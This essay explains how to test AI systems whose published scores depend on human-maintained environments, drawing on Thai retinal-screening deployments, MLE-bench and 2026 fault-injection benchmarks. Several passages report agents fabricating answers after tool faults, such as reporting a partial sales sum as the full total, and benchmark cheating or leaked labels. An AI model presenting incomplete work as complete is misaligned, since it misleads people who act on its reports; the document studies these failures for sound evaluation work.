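# Testing AI systems that depend on environments people maintain

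## What a maintained environment contributes to an AI result

AI systems work in environments that people prepare and maintain. People collect and format the data, install the software, define the task, clear the robot's table after each attempt and restart the server when it hangs. Those who publish a success rate usually name the model and the task but leave out most of this labour. To test how much the result depends on it, a tester lists what people supply, removes some of it under controlled conditions, and measures how often the system still succeeds. Such tests apply to language models that operate a computer as much as to laboratory robots and driverless taxis. An older medical case from Thailand shows why they are useful.

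### The eye clinics in Thailand

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina that can lead to blindness. Early treatment can preserve sight, so health services screen people with diabetes. A nurse photographs the back of the eye and a trained person grades the photograph. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2019) reports a test of a Google deep-learning model, a neural network that learned to grade from labelled examples, on photographs from Thailand's national screening programme. Thailand then had about 4.5 million patients with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists, half of them in Bangkok. On 25,326 photographs, the model caught 97% of the cases that needed referral, compared with 74% for the Thai graders. It raised slightly more false alarms (specificity of 96% against 98%).

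The researchers selected those photographs from a collection of 29,943. They excluded 4,595, about 15%, because the model, the local grader or both had judged them too poor to grade. They also excluded images that showed other eye diseases, and wrote that these exclusions may have inflated the model's performance. The only sign of this in the abstract is the word "gradable".

Working clinics have no such filter. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues watched nurses use the system at eleven Thai clinics and interviewed them about it. Nurses had previously sent each photograph to a specialist elsewhere, and the answer could take ten weeks; the model was supposed to return one in ten minutes. To protect accuracy, its developers had set it to reject any image below a quality threshold. MIT Technology Review reported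 in *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) that nurses were scanning dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and that the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Patients whose images failed had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, sometimes even when the nurse saw no sign of disease in the scan.

The internet connection also caused problems. The model ran on remote servers, so clinics had to upload every photograph. Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* reported outages and upload times of 60 to 90 seconds per image. One nurse told the researchers that her clinic had got through only ten patients in the first two hours, and that people had been waiting since six in the morning. *AI in the "Real World"* (2020), a later analysis of the case, reported that some clinics also had no room suited to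 taking good photographs.

The laboratory accuracy of more than 90% applied to images good enough to grade. In the clinics, the number of images that met that standard changed, as did the time each one took, but this doesn't show that the model had become worse at recognising disease. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that the model rejects 20% of images and reads 90% of the rest correctly. It then gives a correct reading on the spot for 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of all images. The model's threshold for image quality was not obviously too strict. In the 2019 study by Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues, a specialist panel reviewed a sample of images whose quality the model and the Thai graders had disagreed about. The panel sided with the model 71% of the time, so some of the scans that frustrated the nurses were probably unreadable.

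During the fieldwork, the team changed the protocol so that eye specialists reviewed each rejected image alongside the patient's records, where rejection had previously meant automatic referral (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). The system later did better. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports on 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. The system reached 94.7% accuracy on vision-threatening disease and was more sensitive than the retina specialists who re-read every image as a safety measure. Yuan and Lee (2022), in *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, welcomed the result but pointed out that slow internet and trouble with cameras and operators still had no validated solutions.

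Poor photographs also persisted. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Yin and colleagues (2025) sampled 4,537 patients from routine use and found a sensitivity of 97.0% for severe disease, but only 3,941 of those patients had gradable photographs, so about 13% did not. Google announced in *How AI is making eyesight-saving care more accessible in resource-constrained settings* that the model had supported more than 600,000 screenings by October 2024 and that the company was licensing it to partners in India and Thailand.

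A correct reading also needs a health service to follow it up. *Implementation of an integrated system of artificial intelligence and referral tracking*, the registration of a Thai follow-up trial listed by Veeva, reports that very few of the patients referred in the earlier project saw a doctor. *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, 2026) describes a Tanzanian trial with 2,378 participants, in which 35.9% of those who needed referral after AI-supported screening attended a specialist clinic within eight weeks, compared with 18.2% after standard screening. That is a large improvement, but nearly two thirds still did not attend in that time.

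### Support, and who gets the credit

Support is anything a system needs to succeed that people or outside services supply. In the Thai clinics, it included a suitably lit room, a working camera, a nurse with time to take a second photograph, a connection to the server and a specialist to take over the rejected cases. A curated environment is a setting that people prepare and maintain so that the system's inputs are present, clean and stable. A test set of gradable photographs is an example, because someone has already removed the ungradable ones, which a clinic would have to identify during the patient's visit.

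Silent dependence occurs when a result relies on support that reports of it don't mention. Readers then credit the system alone for a score that the system and its environment produced together. This can happen without anyone hiding anything. The 2019 paper disclosed its exclusions in the body, but its abstract reduced them to a single adjective, and press reports of "more than 90% accuracy" left them out. Fixing the lights or paying for a better line is legitimate engineering, so dependence is not itself a defect, but it becomes a problem when a buyer expects the same score without providing the same environment.

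The observations and interviews in the Thai fieldwork cannot show how much of the loss came from lighting, haste, equipment or the camera operator's skill, because all four differed between the laboratory and the clinic. Better lighting might have made most of the rejected images usable, or hardly any. Finding out would require changing the lighting while keeping the other conditions the same.

### Performance and competence

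A system's performance is what it does under the conditions it was given, while its competence is what it could do under others. The distinction comes from linguistics, where Noam Chomsky used it to separate what speakers know about their language from the slips they make in using it. Firestone (2020) argued in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that people who compare humans with machines had neglected it. He defines competence as a system's underlying knowledge, which is internal but can be checked by changing the conditions and observing the system again.

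Two of his examples show how that works. Infants drop their toys as though they knew nothing of gravity. But when psychologists showed them objects that floated without support, a test that requires no motor control, they stared measurably longer, as if surprised. They had the competence, but their clumsy hands had hidden it. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers do not learn to speak, which might only mean that they have the wrong vocal tract. So researchers taught a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky sign language, and he still failed to acquire its syntax. Since signing doesn't depend on the vocal tract, it is much safer to conclude from his failure that the competence is missing.

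Firestone worries mainly about failures that make a machine look less capable than it is, but a maintained environment tends to produce successes that make it look more capable than it is. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has warned since 2017 against judging a machine's competence the way we judge a person's. As Inframethodology's *Performance and Competence* summarises his view, we can reasonably assume that a person who performs one sophisticated task can perform many others, but we can't assume the same of a machine. A person who can grade a retinal photograph can presumably also notice that the lighting is bad and do something about it, but a model's correct grade is no evidence that the model can.

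A tester can mistake a failure in the environment for a limit of the model, or wrongly leave that failure out when judging the product. When a clinic's connection dropped, the model could still grade photographs but had none to grade, so logging "cannot detect retinopathy" would be wrong. But a health ministry choosing equipment for that clinic would be right to count the patient as one the product failed to serve. A log that records what stopped the run, as well as the fact that it stopped, helps avoid both errors. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) discusses the same distinction between lacking an ability and being prevented from using it in language models, where testers need to take the same care.

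If a tester removes support from an AI system, the people it is compared with should lose that support too. Beede remarks that an experienced clinician might know how to allow for variations in lighting, which suggests that poor conditions hurt a person's performance less than the model's. The 2019 comparison cannot show whether this is true, because it excluded any image that either the model or the people found ungradable.

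### Unfamiliar, missing and interrupted inputs

Bad light and a bad connection are different problems, but they are often grouped under "robustness", along with a third problem that nurses handled in the Thai system. The difference is easier to see with an agent, an AI model that acts over many steps by using tools, a computer, a browser or a robot. The harness, called the agent framework in some papers, is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a control loop. Suppose a Thai health office asks an agent to write a monthly screening report from the result files of several clinics.

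The files might give the year as 2569, which is 2026 in the Thai calendar. An agent trained mostly on Western dates could reject every row as an error. This is an example of distribution shift, in which the inputs are all present but differ from the ones the model learned from. Dark and blurry retinal photographs are another example, as is much of the sim-to-real gap, the difference between a robot's performance in simulation and on physical hardware. Testers study distribution shift by varying the content of the inputs.

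Alternatively, one clinic's file might be missing from the folder. The agent then has to notice that it is missing, find out who holds it and get access to it. This is input acquisition, which means getting the data, tools, access or materials a task needs instead of receiving them ready. Skill at reading tables doesn't help with this. The tester removes the file before the run and has to decide whether to leave a way for the agent to get it. If there is no way, the task is impossible as set, and the agent should report that.

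Finally, the connection to the database might drop after half the rows have loaded, even though every file is present and in the usual format. The danger is a silent failure, in which the system does not report the problem and produces a normal-looking monthly report that covers only half the patients. A good agent reconnects and resumes where it left off. If it cannot, it makes a safe stop, which means that it recognises that it cannot continue, stops without causing damage and gives the reason. The Thai model's rejection of poor images was close to a safe stop, but patients still had to spend a day travelling. Testers study interruptions by fault injection, in which they deliberately cause failures such as lost connections or missing files on a recorded schedule, so that every system meets the same fault at the same point.

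Fixing one of these problems may not fix the others. More varied training photographs might have helped with the lighting but would not have sped up uploads. *A Cascaded Edge-Cloud Architecture for Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (2026) addresses the connection instead. Because retinal images can run to 5–20 megabytes, a first model sorts them locally and forwards only some of them to a second model for finer grading. The researchers used APTOS 2019, a public set of labelled photographs, and estimated the savings in data and delay from that same set. They state that this was not a field study, and the design has yet to be tested on a failing rural line.

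### The order of work

APTOS 2019 serves as a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets people compare systems. Benchmarks for agents often run in a sandbox, an isolated copy of a computer or website where the agent can act without affecting the real one. Both are curated environments, because people chose the tasks, installed the software and reset everything after each run. The tester's first job is therefore to list that support, from preparing the data to checking the results.

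The next job is to withdraw it, one kind at a time. A withdrawal test runs the same tasks with and without one kind of support, and the loss has a simple measure:

support gap = success rate with the support − success rate without it

If an agent completes 80 of 100 tasks with the necessary software already installed, and 50 of the same 100 when it has to install the software itself, the support gap for installation is 30 percentage points.

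A gap of zero may mean that the agent managed alone or that a person stepped in. The tester therefore counts interventions, meaning every act by which a person keeps a running system going or corrects it, such as a nurse retaking a rejected photograph. The amount of help that remains also matters, because help can run short, as it did when robotaxis came to a standstill in San Francisco.

A report should give the score together with the support the system had, the difference in score when each kind of support was withdrawn, and the number of interventions. For the Thai model in 2019, even without a withdrawal test, a few lines would have helped readers a lot: 97% sensitivity on gradable photographs, about 15% of the original photographs excluded as ungradable, a working connection required for every reading, and a specialist needed for each image the model rejects.

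## List what people supply before, during and after the task

A careful reader could identify the main items of support for the Thai eye-screening model from the published papers. Most systems need a more methodical search, which produces an inventory (a table with one row for each item of support).

The tester starts by writing down the claim, because it determines where the run begins and ends. For the claim "the model grades retinal photographs", the run begins with a photograph already in the computer. A run that tests whether "the system screens patients for eye disease" has to start when a patient walks into the clinic, so the list includes the nurse, the camera and the lighting. The 2019 laboratory results supported only the claim about grading photographs.

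### Going through a run in time order

The tester then follows one run from start to finish, preferably by watching it, and notes everything that someone else did for the system.

Before the run, people chose the task, usually from a longer list, and wrote its description. They also collected, cleaned and labelled the data, installed the software, opened accounts, granted permissions and calibrated any instruments. The tasks they rejected matter too, because dropping every task with an ambiguous description leaves a clearer set than the original list.

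During the run, the system uses a network, electricity and computing power. A robot may also need someone to restock its parts and put the objects back after each attempt. A software agent may need someone to answer a question, approve a login or restart a frozen machine. People rarely record this work when it goes smoothly, so it is better to watch a run than to read about one.

After the task, people check the output, discard runs they consider invalid and decide what the result means. Discarding runs needs its own row because it can change the score a lot. Suppose a robot succeeds in 45 of 60 attempts and the tester discards ten of the failures as camera faults. The success rate rises from 75% to 90%, but a customer whose camera fails equally often will still get 75%.

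For each item, the tester records who supplies it, how often, at what cost, whether the published report mentions it, and what happens if it stops. If nobody has published a cost, the tester enters "unknown", not zero. Frequency matters because one-off work, such as writing a scoring script, gets cheaper per run as more people use it, while a technician who resets the environment for every attempt costs the same each time. Even one-off work has to be done again whenever a customer brings a new task.

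The entry for what happens if the support stops should include whether the system would halt, carry on with worse results, or fail silently. This is a forecast until someone tests it.

### Why the data rows are hard to fill in

People who prepare data often leave little record of it. For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (2021), Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues interviewed 53 people who built AI for uses such as cancer detection, landslide detection and wildlife protection. The interviews took place between May and July 2020, and 23 of the interviewees worked in India, 16 in the United States and 14 in East and West African countries. The researchers found that 92% had experienced at least one "data cascade", their name for a chain of events in which a problem with data causes trouble later, and 45.3% had experienced two or more in a single project. Some cascades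 took two or three years to show.

"Data Cascades in High-Stakes AI" reports that poor documentation between organisations had set off cascades, or data problems that compound downstream, for 20.8% of the AI practitioners interviewed. One robotics team lost four months of medical data because collaborators had changed its format without understanding the context, and the notes explaining the data were missing. An aquaculture team kept such thorough field notes that a recorded lunch break later helped it trace a fault and save a large part of its dataset.

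The researchers recruited partly through personal contacts and relied on self-reports, so the 92% can't be taken as an estimate for the whole industry. It also predates today's agents. The interviews are more useful for explaining why the record is so sparse. People who build models win publications and jobs, while employers seldom track or reward improvements to data. Nurses, farmers and wildlife patrollers did much of the data collection on top of their usual work. One Indian health worker had told a startup founder that the pay was 3,000 rupees a month regardless of data quality. Such labour should be counted as a cost even when a project's budget omits it.

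Most of the interviewees (74%) had collected data from scratch, but their training had rarely prepared them for this. Sambasivan and colleagues noted that courses used clean "toy" datasets, such as those on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions.

### A worked example: MLE-bench

On Kaggle, an organisation posts a question with some data, entrants submit predictions, and a leaderboard ranks them. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury et al., 2024) turns 75 finished competitions into a benchmark for agents. The agent receives a description and a dataset, and has up to 24 hours to write and run code that trains a model and produces predictions. The main score is the percentage of attempts that would have earned at least a bronze medal against the human entrants. Bronze means the top 10% in competitions with 1,000 or more teams and the top 40% in those with fewer than 250. In one task, APTOS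 2019, people had already taken and labelled the retinal photographs the agent receives.

The OpenAI researchers who built the benchmark began with 5,673 competitions. They excluded those that Kaggle's users had organised and screened the remaining 586 by hand. They kept a competition only if its description was complete enough to solve, it required no downloads from other websites, and its training and test data came from the same distribution. These are sensible rules for a fair contest, but they also remove most of the ambiguity and distribution shift that an agent would meet in ordinary work, and most of the need to find its own inputs.

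The inventory below describes the original 2024 set-up.

| Support | Who supplies it | How often | Cost | Reported? | If it stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Before the run* | | | | | |
| Choice of task | OpenAI's engineers | Once | Manual screening of 586 competitions; hours unknown | Yes, rules in an appendix | The agent must find a question worth answering |
| Question and metric | Competition hosts | Once per task | Unknown | Yes | The agent has no target |
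| Data and labels | Competition hosts | Once per task | Unknown | Briefly, as "clean and well-documented" | The agent has nothing to train on |
| New data split and scoring code | OpenAI | Once; each user runs the scripts | About two days to prepare all tasks | Yes | No score; a faulty split can leak answers |
| Kaggle account and credentials | Whoever runs the test | Once | Small | In the code repository | The data download fails |
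| Installed software | OpenAI | Once, then updates | Unknown | Yes | The agent must install its own |
| Harness | Its developers, with fixes by OpenAI | Once, then repairs | Unknown | Yes, fixes in an appendix | Runs crash or end early |
| *During the run* | | | | | |
| Computing | Tester or cloud provider | Every run | 1,800 GPU-hours for one pass through 75 tasks | Yes | The run halts |
| Access to the model | Model's provider | Every step | 127.5 million input tokens (units of text) per pass for o1-preview | Yes | The harness retries, then the run stalls |
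| Format checker | OpenAI | On request | Small | Yes | More invalid files |
| Upkeep of the machines | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | No | Lost runs |
| *After the run* | | | | | |
| Scoring against past entrants | OpenAI's scripts | Every submission | Small | Yes | No medal count |
| Review of suspected cheating | Human reviewers | Each flagged run | Unknown | Yes, in an appendix | False alarms discredit honest runs |

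Most entries in the last column are forecasts, which can be wrong. Chan and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4o won medals in 9.1% of attempts without a graphics processor (GPU), the chip that speeds up training, and in 8.7% with one. That difference is well within the noise, even though removing the GPU ought to hurt performance. Changing the harness had a much larger effect. The same model won medals in 8.7% of attempts with AIDE, a harness made for Kaggle competitions, and in 4.4% and 0.8% with two general-purpose harnesses.

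The harness row also needs a date, because support that people built to make up for a weak model can hold back a stronger one. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Humanize MLE Agents*, ran two versions of a DeepSeek model on 16 of the tasks. The older version's medal rate rose from 16.7% with DeepSeek's own harness to 25.0% with a specialised harness called ScienceFlow. The newer version's rate fell from 77.1% to 68.8% with ScienceFlow, even though ScienceFlow had four times as long to run.

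### What a high score shows

The best agent in the 2024 *MLE-bench* paper, o1-preview with AIDE, won medals in 16.9% of attempts. The top entry on the leaderboard in OpenAI's *MLE-bench* repository is Disarray, from February 2026, at 77.78%, but its developers disclosed that it used leaked test labels. The best entries without such a disclosure reached 61.33%.

Scores published elsewhere have since gone higher. *Praxist* (Li, Murtadha and colleagues, 2026) reports medals on 60 of the 75 tasks, or 80.0%, for a system that passes tested findings from one round of attempts to the next. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, earned medals on 55 with the Claude Opus 4.8 model. Model use cost $3,054 for Praxist and $38,370 for Claude Code. *Humanize MLE Agents* reports 78.2%, averaged over three runs, for a pair of models that took turns for six hours per task. Claude Opus 5 alone reached 72.4%.

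The difference between 80.0% and 78.2% is too small to rank the two systems. OpenAI lists four tasks whose supplied files reveal answers. Together, these tasks could account for up to 5.3 percentage points of any score on the full set.

Even so, scores near 80% show that current agents are very good at a substantial part of machine-learning engineering. They can choose a method, write the code, train a model and match strong human competitors on most tasks when they are given a clear question, clean data and a fixed metric. The comparison is reasonably fair in this respect because the human entrants were given all three as well, but the humans had older tools and often had weeks or months to work.

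The score doesn't measure whether an agent would have found the question, obtained the data or chosen a sensible metric, because the agent didn't have to do any of these. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that real AI research includes working out the data and the metric. A company that already has the data and a metric can take the score as good evidence for its own case. If it has only a vague complaint from its sales department and some incompatible spreadsheets, it will probably have to do much of the work in the table's "before" section itself.

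### Where to look for unreported support

Appendices are a good place to start, especially the rules for choosing tasks and excluding runs. *EurekAgent* (2026) reports a medal rate of 85.71% on MLE-bench tasks, which is six medals out of seven. The researchers sorted the 22 easiest competitions into tiers by how often earlier agents had won medals, then sampled seven and ran each once. Three of the seven came from the hardest tier, so the sample did not obviously favor the agent, but the score is not comparable with one on all 75 competitions. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) has a good, short disclosure. In a few sentences, its appendix explains how the researchers picked ten competitions and states that they used the benchmark's own data splits and excluded or modified no data.

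Container files, the scripts that build an agent's sandbox, show what people installed in advance. MLE-bench's container file has a setting that leaves out the large Python packages, so a tester can remove that support by changing one word.

Incident logs and public lists of faults show which repairs people have made and which are still waiting. One MLE-bench task, about requests for free pizza, has a data field containing the giver's username, which reveals whether the request succeeded. OpenAI has postponed the fixes so that existing leaderboard entries stay comparable. Project records can also reveal help during the runs themselves. The documentation behind *Evolutionary Ensemble Search* (2026) includes runs in which the system had assistance, and some of its "confirmations" replay an earlier prediction file exactly instead of repeating the search. For physical systems, staffing lists,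 shift rotas and acknowledgements show who helped. If the acknowledgements mention a technician's daily maintenance, the inventory should include it.

The sources an agent can consult are harder to trace. Jin, Li and colleagues warn in *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (2026) that an agent with web search can find the winning solution to the competition it is attempting. Some developers also build libraries of advice from past competitions without saying whether they left out the test tasks. Excluding a task by name isn't always enough, because a later edition of the same competition may reuse its winning code. These concerns contributed to a pause in new submissions to the MLE-bench leaderboard.

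Jin and colleagues measured how much legitimate advice helps by drawing lessons from human solutions to 148 competitions and testing an agent on 12 others that could not have influenced the lessons. The lessons raised the agent's average normalised score by 123.9%. Past entrants' write-ups should therefore have their own row, even when no answers have leaked.

### Hardware and people who only check

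Software engineers who draw up an inventory tend to list only software. In the data cascades study, 75% of the interviewees relied on hardware to capture their data. One described errors that occurred when nobody serviced the eye-scanning equipment every 12 months. Others had traffic cameras that moved in the weather, after which their models failed to detect violations. A container file would not record the servicing or the cameras' positions. An inventory for a robotic laboratory also needs to cover physical work, since even A-Lab, an automated materials laboratory in Berkeley, California, has depended on some manual work.

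People who only check results are also easy to leave out, because the system would produce the same output without them. In the 2022 Thai trial, the model would have graded the photographs the same way without the specialists who re-read them, but its mistakes could have reached patients. Checkers may also work before any agent starts. *DuMateBench* (Niu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) deliberately tests agents in insufficient, unstable and noisy environments, but human reviewers first removed tasks that were ambiguous or could not be solved.

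In MLE-bench, an automated tool searched the logs of medal-winning runs for cheating. It flagged 14.1% of o1-preview's medal-winning runs with AIDE for writing predictions by hand instead of training a model. People reviewed the flagged runs and found that all of the flags were false alarms. If the testers had trusted the tool, they would have thrown out those medals.

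## Withdraw one kind of support at a time and measure the loss

The last column of an inventory lists the predicted effect of stopping each support. A withdrawal test checks one of those predictions by running the same tasks with and without the support. Everything else has to stay the same, including the model, harness, instructions, scoring and time limit.

A tidy benchmark and a messy one differ in difficulty as well as in support, so comparing their published scores, though less work, can't show how much of the gap comes from support. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on three sets of command-line tasks. Each task came in an ordinary version and a version with one change to the environment. On the easiest set, average success fell from 84.1% to 53.4%, and on the hardest it fell from 56.2% to 39.8%. Someone who had only the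 ordinary easy tasks and the altered hard ones would report a loss of 44 points (84.1 minus 39.8), but about 28 of those points come from the difference in difficulty between the two sets.

The harness also has to stay fixed. Changing it made a large difference on MLE-bench, so upgrading it while removing a support can easily hide the loss.

### Absent, degraded or interrupted

For the agent that writes a monthly report from several clinics' result files, the tester can make a file absent but obtainable by moving it from the agent's folder to a shared drive that the agent has permission to open. The tester can degrade the file by deleting half its rows or putting an outdated copy beside it, and can make the supply fail midway by letting the database answer a few queries and then cutting the connection. Each change needs its own comparison with the fully supported run, because an agent that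 is good at finding files may still be bad at noticing that one is incomplete.

A small program placed between an agent and its tools can withdraw tool support. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo and Owotogbe (2026) built one for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. It introduces permanent, temporary or intermittent faults on a random schedule, which testers can repeat by reusing the same seed number. When most of the faults were permanent, the average task score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The larger of the two models tested did not keep a larger share of its score than the smaller one.

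*C-World* (Xi, Liang et al., 2026) describes a similar controller that can also change the task partway through, for example by moving a deadline. Changing the task is a reasonable test of replanning, but it also changes what counts as success, so it can't measure the loss from withdrawing a support.

The timing of a fault also affects the result. *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that for most models, disturbances in the middle of a run did more damage than early or late ones. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) injected four faults into 24 multi-step tasks: a timeout, a missing tool, a renamed parameter and a corrupted value. Timeouts and corrupted values typically struck at the second step. Missing tools and renamed parameters typically struck at the fifth, because they had no effect until the agent called the affected tool. Part of any difference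 between those faults may therefore come from their timing.

The log should also record what the agent could have found out after the fault. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that two runs can have the same fault and outcome even though only one gave the agent evidence of the error, through a later tool call. Only that run shows that the agent overlooked available evidence.

### Checking that the task is still solvable

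If the only copy of a file is gone, a failed run is no evidence of how well the agent finds files. The tester therefore needs proof that someone or something can still complete each task after the support is withdrawn.

Singh and colleagues' automated pipeline, AGNI, alters tasks and checks them using reference solutions. It first has OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solve the ordinary task several times. It then looks for conditions the successful runs relied on, such as a certain folder accepting new files, and changes the environment so that one of them no longer holds. AGNI keeps the altered task only if the original reference solution now fails, an adapted one passes the unchanged scoring, and GPT-5.5 solves the task at least once. A further check rejects tasks on which GPT-5.5 cheated.

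These rules ensure that the change matters and that the task remains possible. Because they exclude harmless changes, the losses that Singh and colleagues measured are probably larger than those the average software update would cause.

People can instead show that tasks are possible by completing them. *ComplexMCP* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contains 47 tasks in an environment with more than 300 tools, many of which depend on one another, and generates tool failures from a seed. Three volunteers worked through the same interface as the models, with the same instructions and one attempt per task. They succeeded 93.61% of the time, compared with 55.31% for the best model, so impossible tasks can explain only a small part of the models' failures.

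Simulated environments need particular care because their faults can lower an agent's score. In *OccuBench* by Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a language model simulates the environment by generating the tools' responses. Eight agents completed 67.9% of their tasks on average when one of Google's Gemini models did this, but only 29.3% when GPT-5.2 did. In one task, the agent had to hand an urgent ticket to a database specialist. GPT-5.2 left the only suitable specialist off the staff list, which made the task impossible. The agent gave the ticket to a manager instead, and this was scored as the agent's failure.

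A tester may also want some impossible tasks, to see whether the agent recognises them. These belong in a separate set, where a safe stop is the correct result. On a solvable task, a safe stop is still a failure, though much less harmful than a false answer.

### Scoring safe stops and silent failures separately

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested four agents on 30 tasks that used real files, databases and a local web server. It injected nine types of fault and compared each final answer with the known correct one. Across 2,100 runs, the agents gave a correct answer in 45.6%, failed honestly in 37.1% and fabricated an answer in 17.3%. In one fabrication, an agent received only half the rows of a sales table and reported their sum, $32,000, as the total for all rows. The correct total was $48,750.

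Agents with similar success rates can fail very differently. DeepSeek-V4 answered correctly in 67.6% of its runs and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 62.9%, but DeepSeek-V4 fabricated an answer in 5.5% of runs and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 19.0%. For an office that acts on the answers without checking them, the gap in fabrication probably matters more than the five-point gap in success.

"Honest failure" in this study is a broader category than a safe stop. It includes runs that ended without any answer, and it can include runs in which the agent damaged something along the way. *ComplexMCP* detects such damage by comparing the state of the software before and after the run. A run passes only if the agent made every required change and no others. A tester can apply the same comparison to runs that stopped early.

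Using only a few categories, tied to a known answer, also helps judges agree. When Kaynar and colleagues had two AI judges sort runs by behaviour, such as "retry loop" or "drift", the judges agreed on 67% of them. They agreed on 94% when they only had to choose between correct, fabricated and honest failure.

### Calculating the support gap

The supported and unsupported runs use the same tasks, so the tester can compare them task by task. For example, an agent might complete 160 of 200 tasks with a support and 124 without it.

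| | Success without support | Failure without support | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Success with support** | 118 | 42 | 160 |
| **Failure with support** | 6 | 34 | 40 |
| **Total** | 124 | 76 | 200 |

The support gap is 80% − 62% = 18 percentage points. Of the 200 tasks, 42 went from success to failure and 6 went from failure to success, which gives the same gap, (42 − 6) / 200 = 0.18.

The changed tasks also determine the margin of error. With *b* tasks lost, *c* tasks gained and *n* tasks in total, the standard error of the gap is approximately

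√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(48 − 6.48) / 200 ≈ 0.032

The 95% interval is the gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 12 to 24 points. If the tester had used a separate set of 200 tasks for each condition and got the same two success rates, the interval would be about 9 to 27 points. An unpaired test would need nearly twice as many tasks in each condition to match the precision of the paired test.

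Some of the 42 lost tasks might also have failed on a second supported run, because agents do not behave identically every time. In Kraishan's experiment, two runs without a fault ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. A missing tool lowered agreement with the fault-free run to 39.9%, but timeouts, renamed parameters and corrupted values produced no more disagreement than ordinary variation did. Testers should therefore run the supported condition at least twice and use the difference between those runs as the baseline for ordinary variation.

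Repeated runs of one task are not independent evidence. Running 40 tasks five times each gives less evidence about how the agent will handle new tasks than running 200 tasks once each. The simplest remedy is to average each task's runs within each condition, take each task's difference between the two conditions, and calculate the confidence interval from those differences.

Sometimes the agent never encounters the fault because it doesn't use the affected tool. Kaynar and colleagues counted all runs assigned a fault, including 118 in which the fault never occurred. Kraishan dropped such trials and analysed 1,694 of 1,920. Keeping them dilutes the measured loss, but dropping them can bias it, since the agent's choices determine which trials remain. An agent that avoids an unreliable tool also deserves credit. It is safer to report the loss over all tasks first and state how often the fault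 occurred.

The report should give both success rates as well as the gap between them, because a system with a low success rate can lose only a few points. On the hardest of the three command-line sets, GPT-5.4-mini fell from 75.9% to 46.6% and Mistral Large 3 from 21.1% to 6.9%. GPT-5.4-mini lost about twice as many points, but Mistral lost a larger share of its successes, two thirds compared with less than two fifths.

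A third run can help explain the gap. Singh and colleagues repeated the altered tasks from the easiest set, adding a line to the instructions that stated what had changed but not how to deal with it. This recovered 71.7% of the loss on average, so the models could do most of the lost tasks once they knew about the change. Without that line, they often saw signs of the change but failed to act on them. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 both recognised the change in about 80% of runs, but GPT-5.5 revised its strategy in 77.5% and Grok-4.20 in only 47.1%. If an operator supplies such notices in daily use, they become a support and need their own row in the inventory.

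### Silent degradation and explicit errors

A tool can fail with an error message, or it can return output that looks normal but is wrong or incomplete. Tests published in 2026 have produced conflicting results on which failure does more harm.

In OccuBench, Hu and colleagues ran nine models on the same 382 simulated professional tasks. The models completed 67.5% of the tasks when the tools worked normally, 62.6% with explicit errors such as timeouts, and 53.4% with silent degradation, where the tools returned shortened lists or left out fields without reporting an error. All nine did worse with silent degradation than with explicit errors.

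In one task, models had to determine whether a 15-unit apartment building earned enough to cover its debt payments 1.20 times, as its loan required. The tool returned records for only two units and gave no warning that the rest were missing. Claude Opus 4.6 detected the mismatch, queried the tool again and received all 15 records. It correctly calculated a ratio of 1.19, just below the requirement. Kimi K2.5 also queried the tool again but received the same two records. It treated the other 13 units as similar and reported a ratio of 1.72, well above the requirement.

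*AgentNoiseBench* suggests the opposite. Wang and colleagues added disturbances to existing benchmarks, requiring that each task remain solvable. On average, outright tool failures hurt performance most, and incomplete responses hurt it relatively little. But the pattern varied by type of task, as GPT-4.1's success rates show.

| Type of task | No fault | Tool call fails | Response incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
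| Airline | 60.4% | 47.9% | 43.8% |
| Delivery | 48.6% | 22.1% | 42.9% |
| In-store | 59.0% | 41.0% | 13.0% |
| Retail | 74.1% | 26.8% | 42.7% |

Small differences in these figures deserve little weight, because Wang and colleagues report GPT-4.1's fault-free delivery score as 48.6% in one place and 38.0% in another. That discrepancy is much too small to explain the reversal between delivery and in-store tasks.

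Much of the disagreement probably comes from how long the faults last. Every fault in OccuBench is temporary, so an agent that sees an error message only has to try again. In the tests by Kaynar and colleagues, agents answered correctly in 60.0% of runs with a timeout, where each retry had an even chance of working. They answered correctly in only 6.6% of runs where the computer permanently denied access to a file, even though every task had an alternative route.

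The answer also depends on which outcome the tester counts. When permission was denied, the agents usually reported the problem, and they fabricated an answer in 15.3% of runs. When they received partial data, they were correct far more often (39.5%) but also fabricated far more often (38.3%). Lasting permission denials are therefore the bigger concern for an operator who mainly wants finished work, while partial data is more dangerous if a false report could do serious damage.

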